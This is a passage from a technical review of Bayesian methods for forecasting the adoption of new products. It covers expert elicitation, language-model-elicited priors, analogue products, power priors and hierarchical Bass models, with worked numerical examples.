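| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

Combining the experts' judgements beat relying on the best expert on almost every measure, and SHELF did best on the two scores that assess the whole distribution. But ten questions and three experts are too few to rank the methods. The experts also looked at the questions again in the SHELF meeting and realised they had misjudged the time period in two of them. Some of SHELF's advantage may therefore come from the extra time rather than the search for consensus.

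The classical weights in this study depended heavily on the format of the questions. Expert 1 got no weight, largely because of four questions that asked for a number of cases per 100,000 people instead of a percentage. Without those four, expert 1 would have had the largest weight, 0.45. This matters for forecasters who ask experts for the number of eventual adopters. Grimm and colleagues suggest that experts may find a proportion easier when the maximum number of adopters is known, as with 231 obstetric units.

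Hanea and Nane compared equal weights with the classical model's performance weights, using its best-performing cutoff, in 63 past studies from Delft University of Technology's collection that had at least ten seed questions. The classical model was clearly better calibrated in 51% of the studies and equal weights in 8%, while in 41% the difference was too small to matter. The classical model's distributions were also narrower in the vast majority of studies. This comparison favours the classical model because the same questions were used to set the weights and judge the result, but Hanea and Nane cite a cross-validation study that reached the same conclusion on questions held back from the weighting.

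A simulation in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) suggests that the cutoff adds little. With eight simulated experts and 20 seed questions, performance weights without an optimised cutoff had errors on new questions 13% to 19% lower than equal weights. With the optimised cutoff they gained little or nothing. Using 20 answers to choose which experts to exclude probably fits the weights to luck.

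Seed questions are the hard part for a new product. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15, in the same format as the real questions and from the same field. For the preterm device, the analyst could have asked the doctors about first-year purchases and peak years of earlier obstetric devices, then checked their answers against procurement records they had not seen. Preparing these questions takes about as much work as collecting analogues, and a forecaster with those records can also build a prior directly from them.

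### Overconfidence and its correction

Of the 322 experts whose scores Hanea and Nane plotted, 73% had a calibration score below 0.05, the conventional threshold for rejecting the claim that an expert's probabilities were right. Of 222 pooled distributions from 74 studies, 6.7% scored below 0.05. Pooling accounts for much of this difference because a mixture covers the range of disagreement between overconfident experts. This is another reason to average the experts' distributions rather than the endpoints of their intervals.

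Pooling whole distributions improves the central estimate too. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, used judgements by 530 experts on 580 quantities. The median of an equally weighted mixture of the experts' distributions improved on the average of their medians by 46%, and the median of a performance-weighted mixture improved on it by 65%. Averaging single numbers works poorly when some experts are very far off. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that errors in experts' point forecasts have such fat tails that the average may not converge as the number of experts grows.

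Better interviews can reduce overconfidence before any pooling. Veen, Stoel and colleagues (2017), in *Proposal for a Five-Step Method to Elicit Expert Judgment*, base their method on the finding that people are bad at putting numbers on variances. The expert first gives a central value by placing chips on a grid and sees the fitted distribution, then gives plausible bounds and sees the updated result. The researchers tried the method with staff at two companies who already made point forecasts in their jobs but were new to stating how uncertain they were.

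Discussion among experts does not reliably improve their judgements. In the neurology study, SHELF's distributions were narrower than the mathematical pools and scored well, but Grimm and colleagues note that consensus methods tend to produce overconfident judgements. Without seed questions, a forecaster cannot tell whether the group has learned something or merely reached agreement. Heavy-tailed priors offer some protection because they leave more probability on values that the experts thought very unlikely.

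Managers usually estimate m for a new product that their firm has already selected, so a prior taken from them is probably too high, even if each of them is an unbiased judge of products in general. *From Noise to Bias* (Feiler and Tong, 2022) reports experiments in which people chose a product, forecast its demand and decided how much to make. Their forecasts for products considered on their own were right on average, but they overestimated demand when they had first picked the product themselves. The likely reason is that every forecast contains some error, and the product that looks best is often the one whose demand was most overestimated.

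### Language models in place of experts

Elicitation is slow and expensive. Vartanova and colleagues point out that every product needs its own study, which is impractical when a firm wants to screen many candidates. Several groups have therefore asked language models for priors. They tested these priors on regression coefficients and population statistics, not adoption curves, but the difficulties would probably carry over.

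Language models are at least as overconfident as people. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models to estimate 400 statistics on health, personality and jobs, with a 95% interval for each. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better, but giving a model more time to reason made no consistent difference. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found that models' 99% intervals contained the answer 65% of the time.

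Both teams corrected this with conformal prediction. Hobor and colleagues set aside 30% of the questions, divided the error of each estimate by the width of its interval, and widened the remaining intervals by the factor that would have covered 95% of the questions set aside. Coverage then came close to 95% in most groups. The correction assumes that the new question resembles the old ones, and it needs dozens of questions with known answers. A panel of three doctors can't answer that many, but a model can answer as many as the analyst can write.

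Language models' central estimates are more useful than their intervals. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 178 statistics from three databases and found a model's prior to be worth about five observations. It then compared o4-mini's priors with a flat prior, updating both with the same real data. With five observations, o4-mini's prior gave the more accurate answer about 70% of the time in all three databases. With 30 observations, it was still more accurate 82% of the time on company finance, but only half the time on health. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

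Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, compared priors from two recent language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with priors that need no outside knowledge. On regressions with 20 to 50 observations, the models' priors gave a clear gain on one of four benchmarks, reducing error by 5.8%, but helped only marginally on two and did harm on the fourth. In a wider set of 18 problems, they helped on six and hurt on four. When Zou and Liu removed the variable names, Claude returned a standard default prior every time, so whatever it contributed came from recognising the variables, and a model has less to recognise in a genuinely new product.

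Asking a language model many times does not replace a panel of experts. Errors in the answers correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated draws, rephrased prompts and models from two companies, and the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer. A forecaster who treats 20 answers as 20 independent experts will get a very narrow prior centred on a shared error.

The most effective safeguard that Zou and Liu tested takes only the prior's central value from the model and chooses the width that makes the observed data most probable. In tests with at least 20 observations, this cut the harm from a badly wrong centre to a quarter of what it was under a standard default prior. Three annual sales figures are too few to show whether a prior for m is too narrow, so in an adoption forecast the width has to come from elsewhere, such as the spread of m among earlier products.

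## Turning the histories of similar products into a prior

The average of earlier products can set the centre of a prior, and the differences between them can set its width. Lilien, Rao and Kalish (1981), in *Bayesian Estimation and Control of Detailing Effort*, took this approach for a prescription drug. Their model covered repeat purchases, word of mouth and the effect of detailing, which is drug company representatives' visits to doctors. They developed priors for its parameters from past products, updated them with the new product's sales, and used the updated estimates to plan marketing.

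Bayesian methods entered diffusion research before the 1984 article by Mahajan and colleagues that Langrené and colleagues credit with introducing them. Lilien, Rao and Kalish set out the method in an MIT working paper of December 1979, *A repeat purchase diffusion model*, and the drug article appeared in 1981.

### The average product

*A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990), the best-known summary of past products, pools 213 applications from 15 articles. The mean p was 0.03 and the mean q was 0.38, the values used for curve A. The paper relates the parameters to the type of innovation, the country and the estimation method, and uses a Bayesian scheme to combine the results with data on a new product. The 213 applications cover fewer than 213 separate histories, because several researchers had worked on the same data.

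Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, fitted the Bass model to 32 successful American consumer durables, from refrigerators to video games. They call their averages similar to those of Sultan and colleagues and to Bass's own, but the three pairs of averages imply very different peaks.

| Collection | Mean p | Mean q | Years to the peak at these values |
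|---|---|---|---|
| Bass, 11 durables | 0.0167 | 0.33 | 8.6 |
| Sultan and colleagues, 213 applications | 0.03 | 0.38 | 6.2 |
| Kohli and colleagues, 32 durables | 0.0076 | 0.276 | 12.7 |

Individual products differ far more than these averages do. Among the 32 durables, p ranges from 0.00002 for the dishwasher to 0.097 for the electric knife, a ratio of nearly 5,000. The range for q is narrower, from 0.055 for fluorescent lamps to 0.67 for food processors. Two products, the electric knife and the trash compactor, account for 59% of the sum of all 32 values of p. Removing them would lower the mean from 0.0076 to 0.0034.

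Logarithms reduce the influence of such extremes and keep p and q positive. The geometric mean (the exponential of the average logarithm) is 0.0015 for p and 0.24 for q. The standard deviation of the logarithms is 1.9 for p and 0.60 for q. If we treat the new product as just another durable, a 95% interval for its p runs from about 0.00003 to 0.08. Some values in that range give a sales peak within a few years and others only after decades, so the prior adds little information to a short sales series.

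The prior has to describe the next product's p, so it must be much wider than the uncertainty in the average p of similar products. With 32 products, the average is uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction, but the next product's p can still differ from it by a factor of about 50.

### Four electronics products

Using only similar products as analogues makes the prior narrower. For a new electronic device, for example, the forecaster might choose the four products on Kohli and colleagues' list that had not reached peak sales when the data ended in 1992.

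| Product | p | q | Years to the peak on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCR | 0.0022 | 0.358 | 14.1 |
| CD player | 0.0017 | 0.358 | 14.9 |
| Personal computer | 0.0031 | 0.253 | 17.2 |
| Cellular phone | 0.0009 | 0.496 | 12.7 |

The geometric means are 0.0018 for p and 0.36 for q, and the standard deviations of the logarithms are 0.51 and 0.27. If the forecaster treats these figures as exact and assumes each logarithm is normally distributed, the 95% intervals are 0.0007 to 0.0049 for p and 0.21 to 0.61 for q.

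Those intervals are too narrow because they ignore the uncertainty in the average and standard deviation, which are estimated from only four products. Even if the four were a random sample from a normal distribution, their standard deviation would be less than half the true one about one time in seven. The standard correction replaces the normal distribution with a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 + 1/4). The interval then extends 3.56 standard deviations on each side instead of 1.96, which gives 0.0003 to 0.011 for p and 0.13 to 0.95 for q.

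The seven other electronics products on the list provide a rough check. For p, the uncorrected interval contains two of them and the corrected interval contains four, with colour television below it and calculators and video games above it. For q, the uncorrected interval contains five and the corrected interval contains all seven. The correction assumes a random sample, but the forecaster chose the four products used for the prior because they resembled each other. If the new device could turn out more like a video game than a VCR, its prior for p should be wider still.

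The next table applies the same correction to three possible groups of analogues.

| Analogues | Standard deviation of ln p | 95% interval for p | Standard deviation of ln q | 95% interval for q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 durables | 1.91 | 0.00003 to 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.07 to 0.82 |
| 11 electronics products | 1.41 | 0.0001 to 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.13 to 0.78 |
| 4 electronics products | 0.51 | 0.0003 to 0.011 | 0.27 | 0.13 to 0.95 |

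Using four analogues instead of all eleven electronics products does not improve the prior for q, because the loss from the smaller sample outweighs the gain from the closer match. It does improve the prior for p a good deal, provided the new product belongs with the four.

### The correlation between p and q

Among the four analogues, the cellular phone has the lowest p and the highest q, while the personal computer has the highest p and the lowest q. A low p delays the peak and a high q brings it forward, so the two partly cancel. The fitted peaks all fall between 12.7 and 17.2 years, with a standard deviation of 1.9 years. If the forecaster draws p and q independently, some draws combine a low p with a low q, which none of the four products had. The peak comes after 20.3 years when both are one standard deviation below average, and after 10.7 years when both are one above. Independent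 draws raise the standard deviation of the peak time to about 3.6 years, nearly double that of the analogues.

The prior should therefore include a negative correlation, but its size is hard to establish. The logarithms of p and q for the four products have a correlation of −0.96, but with only four points a 95% interval runs from almost zero to almost −1. Kohli and colleagues report −0.49 for their durables, but the 32 pairs of coefficients they list give only −0.24, or −0.17 for the logarithms. A correlation of −0.5 would put the standard deviation of the peak time at about 2.8 years. Because these estimates disagree so much, it makes sense to rerun the forecast with correlations of zero and −0.9 to see whether the decision changes.

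Another weakness of the four products as analogues is that their own series were unfinished. Van den Bulte and Lilien's refits showed that q tends to fall and p to rise as such a series grows. The fitted VCR curve peaks early in 1990, but Kohli and colleagues list the VCR as not having peaked by 1992. The prior is therefore probably centred on a q that is somewhat too high and a peak that is somewhat too early. Products with complete histories avoid this problem, but they are older, and a forecaster may doubt that a 1930s refrigerator is a good guide to a new electronic device.

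### The wait between invention and launch

Kohli and colleagues proposed a further input, incubation time, which a forecaster can know before sales accumulate. They measured it from the last patent filed before launch to the year substantial sales began. It averaged 8.3 years, ranging from zero for the electric knife to 23 years for the dishwasher. They expected many of the obstacles that hold back sales before launch to persist afterwards. For example, a cellular phone needs transmission towers, and a dishwasher changes how a household divides its work.

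Products with longer incubation took longer to reach their peak (correlation 0.68). They also had a lower p (−0.41), while the correlation with q was weak (0.18) and not statistically significant. Average incubation time was similar for early and late launches. Kohli and colleagues then regressed p and q on product type, launch year, incubation time and combinations of these. The equation for p explained 43% of its variation.

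Their equation is linear and can give a negative p. It starts from 0.0267 and subtracts 0.0012 for each year of incubation, so even before its other terms it is negative at 23 years, the dishwasher's incubation time. A regression on the logarithm of p avoids this. Fitted to their 32 products with incubation time as the only predictor, it lowers p by about 17% for each additional year. The standard deviation of log p around the regression line is 1.6, compared with 1.9 without the predictor. Knowing the incubation time therefore shifts the centre of the prior considerably but narrows it only a little.

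To test the forecasts, Kohli and colleagues fitted the Bass model to the first four, six and eight years of each product's sales and predicted its market penetration one, two and three years ahead. They compared forecasts from sales alone, from the regressions alone, and from Bayesian combinations of the two.

| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| New product's sales only | 34.3% |
| Prior only: product type and launch year | 37.8% |
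| Prior only: incubation time added | 31.5% |
| Prior and sales: product type and launch year | 33.1% |
| Prior and sales: incubation time added | 26.1% |

The prior with incubation time reduced the error by about a quarter when combined with sales data, and even by itself it beat the sales-only forecast. Adding product type and launch year to the sales data reduced the error only from 34.3% to 33.1%, as expected from a prior as wide as the one for all durables. The advantage of incubation time shrank as more years of sales became available.

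The result probably overstates the benefit. Kohli and colleagues do not say whether they left each product out of the regressions before forecasting it. If they did not, the prior already included part of the outcome, and with only 32 products, one unusual case can noticeably change a regression. The forecasts also went only three years ahead, so the test shows little about m, which matters most in longer forecasts.

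### Choosing and weighting analogues

Forecasters more often choose analogues by judgement. Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014), in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, point out that people may think differently when choosing among options than when estimating a quantity. People tend to use less information when choosing, so a manager may pick an analogue because of one obvious resemblance. Goodwin and colleagues also found that forecasts made before launch rarely include an interval. A forecaster who copies the parameters of a single analogue is, in effect, using a prior with zero variance.

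Combining several similar products reduces the effect of choosing one badly. *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch* (Albers, 2004) describes how Bayus prepared a forecast for high-definition television in 1993. Bayus estimated p, q, m and three price parameters for earlier products and grouped the products into clusters with similar values. Managers then assigned weights to the clusters to make the mixture resemble high-definition television as closely as possible.

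In a simpler case, Albers treats the VCR as 40% colour television, 30% radio and 30% telephone answering machine. Averaging the three products' coefficients with those weights gives p = 0.014, q = 0.674 and m = 91% of the market. The resulting curve fitted actual VCR sales up to their peak worse than a flat line at average sales would have (an R² of −14%), and it put the net present value of those sales at twice the true figure.

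The trouble is that p, q and m work together. Colour television's p, at 0.028, is almost six times that of the other two products, so it dominates the average. Combined with a q from different curves, it makes early sales far too high. Albers instead averages three features of the curves themselves:

1. the period in which sales peak;
2. sales in that period as a share of cumulative sales so far;
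3. the market potential, which Albers takes as twice the number of adopters at the peak.

A spreadsheet solver then finds the p and q that match the first two. For the VCR this gives p = 0.0063, q = 0.695 and m = 83%. The curve accounts for 83% of the variation in sales up to the peak, and the net present value is 9% too low. The example shows that the same weights can produce a good or a bad forecast depending on what the forecaster averages. It is not evidence that managers could have picked those weights in advance, because Albers had the VCR's history available when choosing the illustration.

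For a prior, the forecaster can apply the same idea to the whole distribution by describing the spread of peak times and peak shares among the analogues, drawing from it, and converting each draw to p and q. The weights on the analogues also affect the width of the prior. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the effective number of analogues is 1/(0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²), or 2.9. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it is only 1.5, so a forecaster who relies mainly on one product should correct for a very small sample.

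The market potential m needs rescaling before averaging, because markets differ in size. Albers expresses it as a share of households or of some other maximum. For the household goods on Albers's list, the estimated share ranges from about 30% for curling irons to 100% for colour television. The estimate for the cellular telephone is 45%, which now looks far too low and shows how an analogue with a short history can carry an error in m into the prior.

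Regression is a more systematic way to weight analogues. The forecaster regresses the parameters of many products on their attributes, then uses the new product's attributes to predict its parameters. *Forecasting with a Repeat Purchase Diffusion Model* (1988) applied a version of this to the drug model of Lilien, Rao and Kalish. The paper took a new drug's parameters from doctors' ratings of attributes such as its effectiveness and the range of ailments it could treat, before there were any sales. It then updated the forecast with a few periods of sales. According to Vartanova and colleagues, Lee, Kim, Park and Kang (2014) regressed the Bass parameters of a set of products on expert ratings of product and market attributes. All the products came from one category, so the equation may not apply outside it.

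Regressions on a small set of products easily overfit. Albers reports a 1999 study by Bähr-Sepplfricke of 20 consumer durables and telecommunication services. It related p and q to price changes, running costs, cost savings, time savings, technical risk and suitability as a gift, which meant estimating twelve attribute effects from only 20 products. The equations accounted for 85% of the variation in the data, but in cross-validation they predicted poorly for products left out of the estimation.

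Other countries can serve as analogues too. In a 1996 study that Albers also describes, Ihde pooled data on cellular telephones from 17 European countries and made the parameters depend on national characteristics such as competition and the proportion of women in work. Comparing the same product across countries removes one source of doubt, but the method works only when the product has already spread elsewhere.

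### Counting an analogue's data at a fraction of its weight

The power prior builds the discount for imperfect similarity directly into Bayes' rule. The forecaster starts with a vague prior, π₀(θ), and multiplies it by the likelihood of the analogue's sales raised to a power a between 0 and 1:

prior(θ) ∝ π₀(θ) · L(θ | analogue's sales)^a

Raising the likelihood of the analogue's sales to a power a controls how much those sales count. They are ignored at a = 0 and count in full at a = 1, as if they were the new product's own. With normal errors, raising the likelihood to the power a is the same as multiplying the error variance by 1/a, so 17 years of VCR sales at a = 0.1 carry as much information as 1.7 years.

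The hard part is choosing a. The spread between products gives some guidance. Let v be the squared standard error of the analogue's ln q, and let τ be the standard deviation of ln q between products. The new product and the analogue each differ from the group average, so the difference between them has variance 2τ². A prior centred on the analogue should therefore have variance v + 2τ². The power prior has variance of about v/a. Setting the two equal gives

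a = v / (v + 2τ²)

Suppose the standard error of the VCR's ln q is 0.1, and τ is 0.27, as among the four electronics products. Then a is 0.064, and the 17 years of VCR sales should count as about one year. Many people would guess a much higher a for such a similar product. A long series gives a precise estimate of the VCR's own q, but no information about how far the next product's q will differ from it.

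With several analogues, the forecaster can raise each one's likelihood to its own exponent a, based on its similarity to the new product, and multiply the results. If q is estimated at 0.25 from personal computer sales and at 0.50 from cellular phone sales, the combined likelihood concentrates around a value in between, which neither product had, and it does not widen as the two estimates move further apart. Each exponent also discounts p, q and m equally, although products differ much more in p than in q. Hierarchical models, such as the one in *New Models from Old* (1990), avoid a hand-picked discount by estimating the spread between products together with the new product's parameters.

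### Predicting ownership from a product's attributes

A product with no close analogue may still share attributes with many earlier products. Vartanova and colleagues tested how well such attributes predict ownership, using 65 consumer technologies that reached the market between 2002 and 2018. In 2022 they asked 678 American adults which of the technologies their household owned, and had them rate those they recognised for usefulness, enjoyment, ease of use and the approval of other people. They then predicted the ownership of each technology from its ratings and years on the market, using a regression fitted to the other 64. They measured ownership again in 2025, and in 2026 they repeated the exercise with ratings from two language models.

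| Basis of the prediction | Average error in ownership (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Years on the market only | 14.4 |
| People's ratings added | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.5's ratings added | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7's ratings added | 7.1 |

The language models' ratings halved the error, but both models' training data covered these technologies, and the models may have rated the successful ones more highly for that reason. Vartanova and colleagues checked for this by comparing ratings from earlier and later releases of each model for 16 recent products. They found no pattern that matched the products' success or failure. They could not run the check on the 65 technologies because every release's training data already showed which had become common. For a new product, the average error of 12.0 points with people's ratings may be a safer guide to how wide the prior should be.

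The ratings did not help predict changes in ownership. Between 2022 and 2025 the average technology's ownership moved by only 3.2 points. A prediction from the 2022 level and the technology's age was wrong by 2.56 points on average, and adding the ratings left the error between 2.55 and 2.61. Ownership moved so little that the test could easily have missed a modest effect, but the result gives no basis for a prior on p or q.

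Even for m, the regression's prediction has to be converted, because ownership ten years after launch is m multiplied by the share of eventual adopters who have bought by then. Suppose the regression predicts 12% ownership at ten years. With curve A's p and q, 81% of eventual adopters have bought by then, so m is 15%. With the average p and q of the four electronics products, only 15% have, so m is 80%. An attribute regression can therefore inform a prior for m only when combined with a prior for the speed of adoption.

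The errors also matter more for niche products. Vartanova and colleagues predicted 2027 ownership for 11 products launched in 2025 and 2026, including home robots and a pocket allergen detector, and every prediction was below 8%. With an average error of 7 points, the range around a 1% forecast would include negative ownership. A forecaster can avoid this by measuring errors on the log-odds scale, which the regression already uses.

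### Missing failures, missing years and seasonal sales

Nearly all published adoption histories are of products that succeeded. Kohli and colleagues restricted their list to successes partly because data on failures are harder to find. They also argued that managers expect success and want to know how a product will do if it succeeds. A forecast that assumes success is useful for planning how to meet demand, but a firm deciding whether to build a factory also needs the probability of failure.

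The forecaster can add the probability of failure to the prior. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of launches fail, and that 90% of failures but only 30% of successes have a weak first year. After a weak first year, the probability of failure is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.18), or 67%. With a prior built only from successes, the forecaster would interpret the same weak year as the start of a slow success like the dishwasher, which took 49 years to reach its peak. The failure rate has to come from the firm's launch records or from experts.

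The early years of successful products are often missing too. Kohli and colleagues note that research firms and trade associations often don't bother to track very low sales. Researchers have also followed Bass in starting the series when sales reach 1% to 3% of their peak or cumulative total. This affects p more than one might expect. Suppose the series begins when a share F₀ of eventual adopters have already bought. Substituting F = F₀ + (1 − F₀)G into the Bass equation, where G is the share of the remaining buyers, gives

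dG/dt = [p + qF₀ + q(1 − F₀)G] · (1 − G)

If the count starts after a fraction F₀ of buyers has already adopted, the result is still a Bass curve, but its coefficient of innovation is p + qF₀ instead of p. Kohli and colleagues' colour television series begins in 1954 and gives p = 0.00011 and q = 0.64. Leaving out the first 4% of buyers, who took about eight and a half years to adopt, would raise p to 0.026 and make the peak appear after five years instead of 13.5. Albers's list has colour television peaking in period 4, with p = 0.028. That is 250 times Kohli and colleagues' estimate, mostly because the researchers started counting at different times.

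A prior for p therefore makes sense only if the similar products' series start at the same stage as the new product's. A firm usually counts its own sales from the first unit sold. If it takes p from histories that start at 2% or 3% of the market, it will expect a much faster start than it is likely to see, and may abandon a product that is developing normally.

Seasonality is a further problem with monthly and quarterly sales. Peers, Fok and Franses (2012), in *Modeling Seasonality in New Product Diffusion*, examined monthly sales of flat-screen televisions in ten European markets from 2004 to early 2010. In the United Kingdom, December sales were 89% above the monthly average and April sales were 31% below it. A market can therefore appear to be still accelerating if the series ends in December, or past its peak if it ends in April.

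Peers and colleagues found that ignoring seasonality does little harm in most practical cases if the series covers the whole diffusion process, but biases parameters and forecasts if it does not. Yearly totals remove most of the seasonal pattern but leave fewer observations, which makes the ill-conditioning worse. Adding a separate effect for each month to a generalised Bass model produced good forecasts but underestimated m. The model that Peers and colleagues propose treats a seasonal peak as purchases shifted from earlier or later months, so the peak adds nothing to the eventual total. A forecaster who collects m from published studies of monthly data should therefore check how each study handled seasonality, particularly for recent products whose sales were still growing.

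## Hierarchical models that learn the prior from many products

To build a prior from Kohli and colleagues' durables, the forecaster fitted a curve to each product and then took the average and spread of the fitted coefficients. The second step treats every coefficient as exact, although a product with a short or noisy sales series may have a fitted q that is far off. A hierarchical model combines the two steps by using the sales of all the products to estimate each product's curve and the distribution from which the curves come at the same time.

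### Three levels

1. Sales, given the product's parameters. Sales of product i in year t are mᵢ·[F(t) − F(t−1)] plus an error, where F is the Bass curve with that product's p and q.
2. Parameters, given the group. Each product's ln p, ln q and m (usually as a share of the population) are draws from a common distribution with its own averages, standard deviations and correlations.
3. A prior on the group. Nobody knows those averages and standard deviations either, so they get a prior, usually a vague one.

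Write θᵢ for the parameters of product i and G for those of the group. Bayes' rule then applies to all of them at once:

Pr(θ₁ … θₙ, G | all sales) ∝ Pr(G) · Π Pr(θᵢ | G) · Pr(salesᵢ | θᵢ)

where Π multiplies over all the products, including the new one. Before launch the new product has no sales, so its last factor drops out. Its prior is then the group distribution, averaged over whatever uncertainty about G remains.

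A prior fixed beforehand sets G, at the second level, in advance. A hierarchical model estimates G from the sales histories. Four histories give a much less precise estimate than forty, so the forecast for the new product is automatically wider with four. The new product's sales also revise the estimate of G slightly, which in turn changes the estimated curves of the older products. The drawback is that a hierarchical model needs every product's sales series, or at least a standard error for each coefficient, while a fixed prior needs only published coefficients.

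### What shrinkage does to an estimate

With normal distributions and a known group, the estimate for one parameter has a simple form. Let y be the estimate of ln q from the product's own sales and s its standard error. Let μ be the group's average ln q and τ the standard deviation of ln q between products. Then

estimate = w·y + (1 − w)·μ, with w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

This pull towards the group's average, called shrinkage, is strong when the product's own data are weak (large s) or when the products resemble each other (small τ).

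Suppose each fitted ln q for the four electronics products in the last section has a standard error of 0.15, an invented figure. Estimation error then accounts for 0.15², or 0.023, of the 0.076 variance among the four values. The remaining 0.053 reflects real differences between products, so τ is 0.23, not the 0.27 calculated from the raw spread. The table adds a new product with a q of 0.60 estimated from its own sales.

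| Product | q from its own sales | Standard error of ln q | Weight on its own sales | q after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 0.253 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| VCR and CD player | 0.358 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Cellular phone | 0.496 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| New product, early | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| New product, later | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

The estimates for the personal computer and the cellular phone move towards the middle because the lowest and highest fitted values are probably extreme partly by luck. The new product's estimate starts close to the group average of 0.36 and moves away as its sales accumulate. The table uses fixed values of μ and τ, estimated from the four older products, whereas a full model would let them vary too.

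### Lenk and Rao's durables

Peter Lenk and Ambar Rao applied this structure to the Bass model in *New Models from Old*. Many forecasters used a linear regression of yearly sales on the cumulative number of adopters and the square of that number. Because this regression has numerous known shortcomings, Lenk and Rao first replaced it with a nonlinear regression that fits the closed-form Bass curve directly.

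They then set two stages of priors on the curve's parameters. The first-stage prior describes how the parameters vary among products, and the second-stage prior expresses the uncertainty about that variation. They estimated both from the sales of a variety of dissimilar new products, so the forecaster does not have to decide which earlier product the new one resembles. Before launch, the forecast is the average over the first-stage prior, so every new durable starts with the same forecast unless the forecaster adds information about the particular product, which Lenk and Rao explain how to do.

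The forecast adapts to sales from the first figure onward, partly through the correlations in the first-stage prior. Suppose the group resembles the four electronics products, with a correlation of −0.5 between ln p and ln q, and the forecaster knows m. If first-year sales imply a p of 0.0030, one standard deviation above the average of 0.0018, the expected q falls from 0.36 to 0.31. It falls because earlier products with a quick start tended to have less imitation, even though the new product's own sales do not yet provide evidence about it.

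Lenk and Rao present early forecasting and adaptation as the method's two main advantages, since other methods either used the linear regression or gave reasonable forecasts only after sales had passed their inflection point. The drawback of using dissimilar products is a wide first-stage prior, like the one for all 32 durables in the last section. The forecast before launch is then an average of very different curves, so a planner should give more weight to how the forecast changes in the first few years than to where it starts.

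### Digital technologies in 30 countries

The most fully documented recent application is *Cross-country cross-technology digitalisation*, a European Central Bank working paper by Hoffreumon and Labhard (2022). They used OECD surveys of the share of people or firms using a technology in 30 countries between 2005 and 2020. They count 14 technologies, but their tables list 13, eight for households (such as Internet banking and social networks) and five for businesses (such as broadband and customer relationship management software). They kept only combinations of country and technology with at least nine observations.

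Their curve is a generalised logistic, which has no innovators. The expected share of adopters in year t is

m / (1 + e^(−q(t − t₀)))^(1/ω)

where m is the ceiling, q the speed, t₀ the timing and ω a shape parameter. When ω is 1, this is the ordinary logistic curve and half of the eventual adopters have adopted at t₀. At ω = 0.5 the share at t₀ is a quarter, and at ω = 1.5 it is 63%.

Hoffreumon and Labhard used a beta distribution for the survey results because these are shares between 0 and 1, and a normal error can put probability outside that range. Each country has a concentration parameter, which works like the number of respondents in an imaginary survey. The higher it is, the closer the reported figures lie to the curve. The curve's ceiling, speed and timing are each the sum of a country effect and a technology effect, and for the ceiling a logistic function converts the sum to a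 share.

| Quantity | Prior | What the prior implies |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, m | Normal(0, 1) for each country effect and each technology effect | 95% interval from 6% to 94% of the population |
| Speed, q | Normal for each effect, with the average and spread estimated from the data | A new technology's speed resembles past ones |
| Timing, t₀ | As for speed, but the average of the technology effects has a standard deviation of 10 years | Almost no information about a new technology's date |
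| Shape, ω | Uniform from 0.5 to 1.5 | Moderate asymmetry in either direction |
| Concentration | Gamma(5, 1) | Noisy survey figures |

Hoffreumon and Labhard describe their model as close to Lenk and Rao's, which covered a single market and depended on priors chosen to keep the algebra solvable. Faster computers and modern sampling methods have removed the need for such priors.

Among household technologies, they found that the Internet and Internet banking were adopted fastest and e-commerce between individuals slowest. Countries differed mostly in the timing of adoption. Iceland was about 3.4 years ahead of the typical country, and Mexico was about three years behind. Late-adopting countries did not generally catch up by adopting faster, at least for the business technologies.

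Adding the published country and technology effects according to the formula gives a negative speed in an average country for five of the 13 technologies, which would mean falling adoption. The tables probably leave out a constant or a transformation, so the published speeds are safe for comparing technologies but not for redrawing the curves.

### Pooling the speed but not the ceiling

Hoffreumon and Labhard treat the adoption speed of a completely new technology as a mixture of the speeds of all past ones. They do this to avoid judging which earlier technology is most similar, a judgement that they think often decides the forecasts in the media. They don't pool timing in the same way, because the date of one invention doesn't help predict the date of the next.

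They also use a vague prior for the ceiling. People and firms adopt what benefits them, and there is no reason to expect every technology to benefit the same share of the population. They assume only that a technology that statistical offices track will usually reach a significant part of the population, and they want the data to determine the ceiling "relatively early on".

Early data rarely determine the ceiling, m. Baek and colleagues showed that a forecaster needs far fewer adopters to estimate q than to estimate m. Hoffreumon and Labhard thus borrow information about the parameter that a technology's own data soon reveal, and none about the ceiling, which those data leave uncertain for years. This does little harm to forecasts a year or two ahead, because the ceiling hardly affects them. But after three years of data, the model's estimate of the eventual number of users would still be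 close to its prior.

When the prior is vague, unusual data can distort the estimated ceiling. Hoffreumon and Labhard estimated a higher ceiling for teleconferencing than for the Internet, on which it depends. They suspect that the jump in use during the pandemic caused this by making the technology look as if its adoption were still accelerating. A prior that capped the ceiling of an Internet service at that of the Internet would have ruled out that estimate.

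Pooling the ceiling would also have a drawback. Customer relationship management and resource planning software are of little use to many firms, and Hoffreumon and Labhard estimate lower ceilings for them than for broadband. Thirteen technologies that differ this much would give a wide distribution for m, but it would still pull a niche product's estimated ceiling towards the average.

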